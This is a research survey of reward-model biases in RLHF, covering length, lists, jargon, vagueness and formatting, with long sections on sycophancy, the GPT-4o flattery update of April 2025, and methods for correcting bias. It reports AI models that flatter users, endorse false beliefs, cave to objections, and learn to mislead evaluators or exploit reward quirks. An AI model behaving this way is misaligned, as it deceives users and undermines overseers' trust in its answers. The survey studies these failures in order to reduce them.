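Bias in the training labels is a more serious candidate explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer was structured as a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Reward models could have learned both preferences from the labels. For length and vagueness, however, the labels followed roughly the same pattern as the verdicts on the rewritten pairs, where people preferred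 the shorter and more specific answers, so the labels contained no preference for padding or vagueness that the reward models could have learned.

A better explanation is that some features occurred together in training. An ordinary answer that covers many aspects of a question probably also gives some detail on them, so comparisons between such answers don't show whether people preferred the breadth or the detail. A reward model that attributes part of the preference to each can then overrate the vague rewrite, which has the breadth without the detail, just as the model in the quality-and-length example overrated the padded answer. Extrapolation from the same data happened to work for lists, which people liked even more in the controlled pairs than in the training data.

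Vagueness in this sense is different from caution, and a reward model can favour sweeping claims while penalising admitted doubt. Fein and colleagues put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before otherwise unchanged answers. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. When the phrase came before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

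This explanation is an inference. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that features in the training data often occur with other, uncontrolled factors, but they didn't measure how closely breadth and detail go together in the Skywork data. The data may include a few examples where one appears without the other, in which case enough comparisons of the same kind would eventually correct the reward.

### Small samples, imperfect rewrites and different judges

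Removing ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs for each feature, which is enough to establish the main differences. People and reward models differ by 26 points on length and 27 on jargon, and both differences are more than 3.5 times their standard errors.

The conflict rates are less reliable because the human verdicts on individual pairs are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people voting at random would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes chose "tie". Even an ideal reward model would conflict with many majorities this weak. The overall shares are more reliable, since random votes would make a dislike of padding harder to see but would not create one.

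Imperfect rewrites are a bigger problem. Reber and colleagues' method cancels side effects only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and some of the instructions make this unlikely. To remove jargon, GPT-4o had to use simple language that a non-expert could easily understand, which may make the answer clearer than an ordinary one. In the published example of vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of short labelled points. The reward models favored list structure in 89.5% of pairs, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. For structure, the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o really received that instruction, the results for structure are unreliable.

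The judges may also have had different tastes from whoever labelled the training data. If the original labellers liked technical answers and the Prolific participants didn't, the reward models learned the preferences of a different group. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 human comparisons, reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. Differences in age or nationality are therefore an unlikely cause, but expertise could still matter, since a doctor may welcome terms that a random participant finds tiresome. The Skywork collection combines several datasets, including one built to counter known biases, so its labels don't represent any single group. The objection is strongest for jargon and weaker for length, where the training labels and the new judges seem to agree. Having the same people judge both ordinary and rewritten pairs would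 test it.

### Bold text, paragraphs and exclamation marks

Other tests vary the formatting of answers whose correctness is known. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one such benchmark, RM-Bench, in which a language model rewrites each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard pairs. Both sets use the same underlying answers, so a reward model that judged only content would do equally well on both.

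In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The models were 84% to 92% accurate on Easy pairs and 34% to 54% accurate on Hard ones. The researchers then used a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler components to find internal features that respond to formatting marks, and switched off ten of them.

| Average of six reward models | Before | After |
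|---|---|---|
| Easy: style favours the correct answer | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: style favours the wrong answer | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 30. The remaining 30 points may come partly from length, which varies along with formatting in RM-Bench, and partly from formatting signals elsewhere in the network.

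In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) counted particular marks in ordinary answers. The table gives the accuracy of two reward models on RewardBench when the better answer had more of a feature than the worse one, and when it had less.

| Feature | 7 billion parameters: more | 7 billion parameters: less | 70 billion parameters: more | 70 billion parameters: less |
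|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% | 77.9% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Paragraphs | 93.2% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% | 71.1% | 97.9% | 90.7% |

Length barely affects the larger model, but its accuracy is 7 points lower when the better answer has fewer exclamation marks. For bold text, every accuracy in the "less" group is either 66.7% or 100%, which suggests that the group contains only about three pairs. The answers also differ in content, so some of the gaps may reflect harder questions.

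The same pattern appeared when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model's top pick was longer than its bottom pick in only 51% of cases, but had more bold text in 67% and more exclamation marks in 65%. A reward model can therefore be neutral about length and still be biased towards other features.

A policy trained on a reward model's preferences can pick up such a bias. Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on preferences from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Bold markers per answer rose 43%, from 14.8 to 21.2, while length rose only 16%. Exclamation marks rose from 0.42 to 0.50 per answer, but fell to 0.24 when the preferences came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

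### Counterfactual pairs as training data

A few counterfactual pairs can also teach a reward model how much a feature should count. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added pairs of texts differing only in formatting, with the formatted version deliberately mislabelled as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Ordinary comparisons rarely isolate formatting, so a few pairs that do can have a large effect, whether their labels are right or wrong.

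Bharadwaj and colleagues used this effect to reduce bias. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

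| Feature | How often the models choose the version with more | Conflict with people | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Conflict on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% and on sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, since the reward models initially favored these features no more than people did.

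The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. The answer with the added feature always loses, so each training step lowers the weight on that feature, and for length, vagueness and sycophancy the set contains no other examples that would raise it again. Adding a list can also improve an answer, and if it improves the losing answer enough to make it the better one, the label is wrong. A balanced set would also include pairs in which the winning answer has the feature, and would get new human judgements wherever the feature might matter.

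Models can prefer a feature about as often as people do and still disagree with them about which answers are better, which explains much of the remaining conflict. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' rate of choosing jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. But the models still disagreed with people on more than a third of the jargon pairs, about as often as if the two groups had chosen independently at those rates.

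The test pairs also came from the same rewriting model and similar instructions as the training pairs, which may make the results look better than they should. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of training on real Arena votes in which people had chosen the shorter or plainer answer. Before the training, five reward models agreed with between 20.3% and 50.7% of these votes. Training on rewritten pairs raised the lowest score to 35.3%, raised two others by about 3 points, and lowered the highest to 48.2%. Some of the votes are probably mistakes, because selecting cases where people rejected the more elaborate answer also selects cases where they rejected a better one. Such mistakes make a high score hard to reach, but they don't explain why the gains were so uneven.

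A developer also has to know which features to rewrite. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest why a reward model had scored one answer above another, without giving it a list of candidate features. They tested each suggestion by adding the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Suggestions from GPT-4o changed the reward as predicted in both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Training on the test results raised the rate to between 38% and 48% across three reward models, so most suggestions still failed at least one test.

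## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. Reward models that favour padding or vagueness go against what most people prefer, but people may reward sycophancy when they compare responses. In that case, a reward model that favours flattery has learned the preferences recorded in those comparisons.

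In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.63 points higher, from a baseline of about 4.9, and said they were more likely to come back. The responses also left them 2.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.34 points less likely to try to repair matters.

### Convincing answers to mistaken users

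Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and predicted the human choices from those features. The predictions were 71.3% accurate, about as good as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

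"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts stating 266 common misconceptions to compare three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. The sycophantic answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

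The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections were also less detailed. The 45% figure is stronger evidence, although the sycophantic answers had an advantage because only they were selected from thousands of samples.

Five crowd-workers also compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered. Their mistakes probably came from sharing the misconception, or from being unable to check the facts because they had no internet access.

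Training on such a reward doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

### How a slight preference grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy agree more. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of endorsing it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing responses and $m_0$ the average over the others, weighted by how often the reference model writes each. From the formula for the best policy, the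 probability of agreement changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the reference model never endorses the belief, $p$ is zero and nothing changes.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers then choose the endorsement 62% of the time.

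| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Policy endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

When $\beta$ is large, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if endorsing responses have the higher average, but a few very high scores can dominate when $\beta$ is small. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The endorsements have the higher average, so agreement rises slightly at $\beta = 10$, but it falls at $\beta = 1$ because the policy moves towards the rare corrections that score 5.

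Shapira and colleagues relate the reward gap to the comparisons by taking all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting response and averaging the log-odds that the endorsement wins. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, endorsements get the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Endorsements can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if nine endorsements in ten beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, endorsements win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

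This derivation assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. This leaves no gaps in coverage, so a biased reward can only come from biased judgements. The theory can therefore show what labelling bias would do, but not whether it is the actual cause.

The experiments don't settle this either, because they use reward models that were already trained. For each question containing a user's mistaken suggestion, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses made agreement more common on those prompts as $N$ grew, and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

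The 30% to 40% figure may be too high or too low. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses. For the responses that agreed with the user, they told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong. A reward model that rewards a confident tone would score these responses higher whatever their content, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. In one of the published prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a factual error.

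### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses one:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every value of $\beta$, which cancels the half-point advantage and returns the policy to 20%. Among all policies that agree no more than the reference model, this one is closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced. It keeps the reference model's own sycophancy.

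The penalty requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, for example by leaving out the evidence against them. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in feedback appears to have had this kind of effect in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

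The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

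The standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users and released it. After seeing how the released model behaved, the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

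A trial with users could hardly have caught a bias in user feedback, because trial users give the same kind of feedback as the users whose clicks trained the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in the trial. But OpenAI did not publish the feedback data, and it calls its account of the causes an early assessment because it released several changes together. We therefore can't tell how much of the shift toward flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

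Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophancy than judgements by independent labellers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

### Do labellers choose the pleasing error?

Labellers may favour agreeable answers because they enjoy agreement, or because they want accuracy but cannot check the facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), feedback training made a model's wrong programs more convincing, and human evaluators misjudged 45.7% of its programming answers, up from 31.3% before training.

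A learned reward could favor agreement with the user even if the feedback is unbiased. Users are often right, so correct answers often agree with them. If few comparisons include both a correct answer that disagrees with the user and an incorrect one that agrees, a reward for agreement fits the data almost as well as a reward for correctness.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how often real datasets contain such comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and how each response treated them. Its judgments matched the human majority on 92% of a test set. The table restates their results for only the pairs in which exactly one response made the mistake.

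| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one response agreed when it should have challenged | 15.2% of pairs | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| People chose that response | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Only one response challenged a valid claim | 14.4% of pairs | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| People chose that response | 41% | 26% | 39% |

These comparisons are not rare. HH-RLHF alone supplied about 2,700 pairs in the first row, and people were slightly more likely to choose the response that wrongly agreed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, because most pairs are ties and the net difference across all pairs is only 0.1 to 2.3 points. But ties give little information about how much agreement should count, and in the theory above, a 58% preference is enough for a large change. The responses in a pair also differ in length, warmth and detail, so some of the 58% may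 have nothing to do with agreement.

The lower half of the table points to a confound. People clearly disliked unjustified challenges, especially on Arena. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones could combine both results into a general preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid, yet still teach a broader association between agreement and reward. They audited the labels without training a model on them, so this remains a hypothesis.

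The preference for agreeable responses also depends on who judges. On moral or interpersonal questions where the user's claim was invalid, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points on Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It led by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers play the part of the user, and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values. This fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts. Across all claims, though, the lead was larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than on Arena (8.6 points).

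### Sycophancy from correct labels

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, show that a reward model can learn to favour agreement even when every label is correct. In their data, a user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the factually correct response always wins. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the winning responses when the user's suggestion was correct, and in front of 20% of the losing responses when the suggestion was wrong, so the phrase usually accompanied a correct answer. When they changed these proportions in the test data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, no better than guessing. The reward model was a small network on top of an old text encoder, so a stronger one might have relied less on the phrase.

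In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the open language model OLMo 3 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly. They then objected to its answers, with remarks ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after training on demonstrations, and 32% of the time after DPO on about 260,000 comparisons.

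The comparisons didn't reward agreement with errors. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response won only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the model never wrongly gave in. The data therefore contained almost nothing about how to respond to an unjustified objection.

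The increase came mainly from how the developers made the pairs. In about half of them, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the winning response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing one. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. These labels fit both a reward for quality and a reward for resembling the large model, and the second extends to situations the data never covered. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the winners and losers gave a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

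Where the data tested endorsement of false premises, the labels were mostly correct, although the rule that the large model always wins could be called a labelling bias. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, and the model stayed just as sycophantic. The tendency was spread thinly across ordinary-looking text, so a developer could not have found it by reading examples.

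### Evidence that would separate the causes

A developer can distinguish the causes of sycophancy by asking labellers to choose between a response that correctly disagrees with the user and one that pleases the user but is wrong. The developer first collects these comparisons from labellers working unaided, then from labellers who are given the facts.

| | Labellers like agreement | Labellers can't check the facts | Data lack such comparisons |
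|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided labellers choose | The error | The error, mostly on hard questions | The correct answer |
| Labellers with the facts choose | The error | The correct answer | The correct answer |
| Adding the unaided judgements to training | Sycophancy stays | Sycophancy stays on hard questions | Sycophancy falls |

No published experiment covers the whole table. The crowd-workers' judgments of misconceptions in 2023 fit the middle column, but nobody repeated the test with the answers supplied. The OLMo 3 results fit the last column, but nobody added comparisons with unjustified objections to see whether the rate fell. The higher ratings for sycophantic responses fit the first column, at least for questions about people's own conduct, where there may be no fact to look up.

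### What people value and what they notice

Collecting these pairs would fill the gap in coverage, but it would still not determine the reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a labeller who has limited time and attention. For two responses, let $\Delta$ be the difference in value that the labeller would see after full consideration. The log-odds of their actual choice are

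$$d + a\,\Delta.$$

Here $a$ is the labeller's attention, which is zero if they notice nothing relevant. The default $d$ is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to its considered value, such as its warm tone or its position on the screen.

Suppose that 40% of labellers choose a correct disagreement and 60% choose a pleasing error. The log-odds for the correct answer are then −0.41, and very different labellers could produce them:

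| What labellers are like | Value of correct answer over error, $\Delta$ | Attention, $a$ | Default, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value agreement more than accuracy | −0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| They value both answers equally, but a warm tone sways them | 0 | 1 | −0.41 |
| They value accuracy, but rarely notice the error and like the tone | 2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |

All three rows predict the same 40%, so more votes on this pair wouldn't show which is correct. Xing proves that for any set of pairs, and whatever rewards and levels of attention one assumes, some set of defaults reproduces every choice probability exactly. The ambiguity would remain even if people had compared every possible pair of texts. The candidate rewards differ even on the pairs people judged, which is not the case when the ambiguity comes from a gap in coverage.

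The proof allows a separate default for every pair, and with that much freedom almost any theory fits the data. Without defaults, the majority choice would at least show which of two responses people value more. But a very simple kind of default is enough to hide sycophancy. If each response has a fixed amount of surface appeal that adds to its chances in every comparison, the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and the learned reward is value plus appeal, so the developer could not detect the problem from the fit.

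Uneven attention can cause errors even without defaults. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over both B and C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. Even with no default and a known level of attention, cutting attention to a tenth of its value multiplies the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better by about 100. Giving labellers the facts could therefore help more than hiring many more of them.

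Comparing different labellers can help, but only if they don't all have the same weakness. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover the features that every labeller cares about and discard those that matter only to some. They point out that this method can't distinguish an irrelevant feature that sways everyone from one that matters. If nearly everyone likes to hear that they are right, the method would keep the preference for agreement.

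Other measurements, such as response time, can provide some of the information missing from a choice. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about how much closer one bar was, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times may be harder to interpret for text, because a labeller who misses a factual error in a pleasing answer may decide as quickly as one who sees a clear difference.

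## Attempts to remove the ambiguity

Most corrections for a biased reward model target one feature, usually length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment on what else changes when such a correction works. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model from Liu and colleagues, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted a penalty for every token:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

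They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four times at each value with different random seeds. All twelve runs used prompts from UltraFeedback and the same KL penalty. Each run lasted 600 steps and cut responses off at 256 tokens. The tests included 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. On the open questions, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

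| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the penalty at $\lambda = 8$, the model got many more open questions wrong but reported slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and judged the penalty a success.

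The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models already score confident answers higher, so a penalty on words further discourages hedging. The researchers didn't test this directly, and it accounts for only part of the result, because dropping hedges doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4. They also didn't check whether the penalised models declined to answer more often.

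The damage also depended on the size of the penalty. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The damage was clear at $\lambda = 8$, where answers became much shorter than before training, but the four runs varied a lot, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy on open questions.

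### Why a fixed test can't tell the outcomes apart

A correction for length bias can remove it, move it to another feature, or overcorrect and lower quality without affecting any other surface feature. The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

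A small example with two surface features, length and confidence, shows why. Suppose only accuracy matters, but the learned reward is accuracy plus length plus confidence, and the developer removes the length term. Let every feature have variance 1 and a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and let $\beta = 1$. The formula for the best policy then implies that removing the length term changes each feature's average by minus its correlation with length. Length falls by 1, and the changes in accuracy and confidence depend on how they correlate with length in the starting model's answers. Every nonzero correlation in the table is 0.5 or −0.5.

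| Long answers from the starting model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias moved to confidence |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correction leaves the weight on confidence at 1. When confidence rises, it is because the old reward for length had favored long answers, which tended to hedge.

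Now suppose the developer tests both rewards on a fixed set of answers from some other source. The answers, including their length, confidence and true accuracy, are the same in all four cases, and so are the two reward functions. Any score computed from them, such as ranking accuracy, correlation with length or agreement with the true reward, is therefore the same across the cases. The outcome still differs because it depends on the starting model, which the test leaves out. The published proof uses the same construction with slightly different correlations.

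The theorem shows that such scores can't determine the outcome, but they may still be informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 for best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

A developer also usually knows the starting model. If the test answers come from that model, weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what the trained policy will write. The estimate is unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes text that the starting model rarely produces, and sparse feedback leaves the reward least certain on that text.

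### Measuring the text that the policy writes

A developer can tell the outcomes apart by training or selecting with both the old and the corrected reward, then comparing the resulting text. The developer measures the change in true quality and in every surface feature other than the one the correction targets. A second theorem proves that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, and the proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these changes. The recommended minimum is to track length, confidence and sycophancy, using at least two different starting models.

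This requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is hard to get for something like a letter of condolence. It also covers only the features on the developer's list. Another group audited the Skywork reward model from the length-penalty experiment, comparing its preferences with those of a strong language model. Of 17 candidate features, 10 counted in a text's favour with the reward model but against it with the language model. These included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to list.

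*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on reducing bias, and none of them reports enough to establish that a bias was removed rather than moved:

- Five show true quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from new tests by the survey's authors.
- Twelve found that policies improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift.
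- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's text.

No work in the survey measured confidence in the policy's text. These gaps are not evidence that the corrections failed. A developer may reasonably prefer a policy that improved overall to one with complete measurements.

Huang and colleagues' length correction nearly removed the overall correlation between reward and length on general requests. But in one of the new tests, on school mathematics, the corrected scores from all five reward models rose with length among solutions to the same problem. When the AllenAI model picked the best of 64 solutions, the correction lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

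The theorem matters in practice only if surface features are correlated in real text. To check this for length and sycophancy, the researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all the posts, Reddit users had judged the writer at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than answers that did not (95% interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for the model and the post. Criticism may take more words to justify. Siding with the writer in a separate one-word verdict was not reliably linked to the length of the full answer.

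A length penalty could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, but the length-penalty experiment showed no clear sign of this. At the three penalty levels, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its correct answers when a user objected. However, the experiment measured only giving in on facts, which is a different kind of sycophancy from approving of someone's conduct.

### Comparisons on the policy's own text

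One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. In the quality-and-length example, the original pairs determine only that $w_q + w_l = 1$. Once the policy starts writing padded answers, labellers can compare one with an ordinary answer. They prefer the ordinary answer 73% of the time, which means that the padded answer's true reward is −1:

$$-w_q + 3w_l = -1.$$

Together, the two equations have only one solution, $(1, 0)$. Counterfactual pairs and tree-structured comparisons can also resolve this kind of ambiguity, but a developer has to decide in advance what to vary. Here, training produces the relevant cases, because it makes the policy write text that the current reward scores too highly.

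*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this procedure. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, labellers judge them, and DPO fits a new policy to those pairs.

Their coverage number compares how much the features vary in the ideal policy's text and in the text that labellers judge. It is the largest ratio of the first variance to the second along any direction among the features, so a high number means poor coverage. Let $C$ be the highest coverage number of any policy within a distance $R$ of the ideal one, where $R$ is large enough to include the starting policy. $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$.

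If each batch has more than about $C$ comparisons, the first round produces a policy closer to the ideal one. Coverage is better there, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the total number of comparisons is of the order

$$C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{with new pairs each round,}\qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{with pairs from the starting policy only.}$$

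The second figure is a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs. If $C$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the totals are about 4.6 million and 10 billion, ignoring constants.

Because the judgements vary randomly, $n$ comparisons can't reduce the typical error much below $1/\sqrt{n}$, however well a developer chooses the pairs. The fast rate can therefore hold only while $\varepsilon$ is above roughly $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.001 in this example.

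Kim and colleagues also tested the procedure on language models. It beat DPO on fixed data, and the policies kept improving from round to round.

The theory assumes that judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and are based on the true reward. If labellers prefer pleasing errors, new rounds of feedback will teach the policy to make them more reliably. New human judgements are also slow and expensive to collect, so many developers use a language model as the labeller. Repeated training on the same model's judgements can lead to overfitting or degenerate text.

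The reward must also be a weighted sum of fixed, known features, and the ideal policy's text must vary in every direction across those features. The second requirement resembles feature overlap, and it fails if the ideal policy's answers always get longer as they get better. Kim and colleagues remove the need for this variation by choosing some of the responses before training so that the features vary as widely as possible. They prove that two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting policy's coverage. A developer would have to know the relevant features and obtain responses that combine them in the chosen ways.

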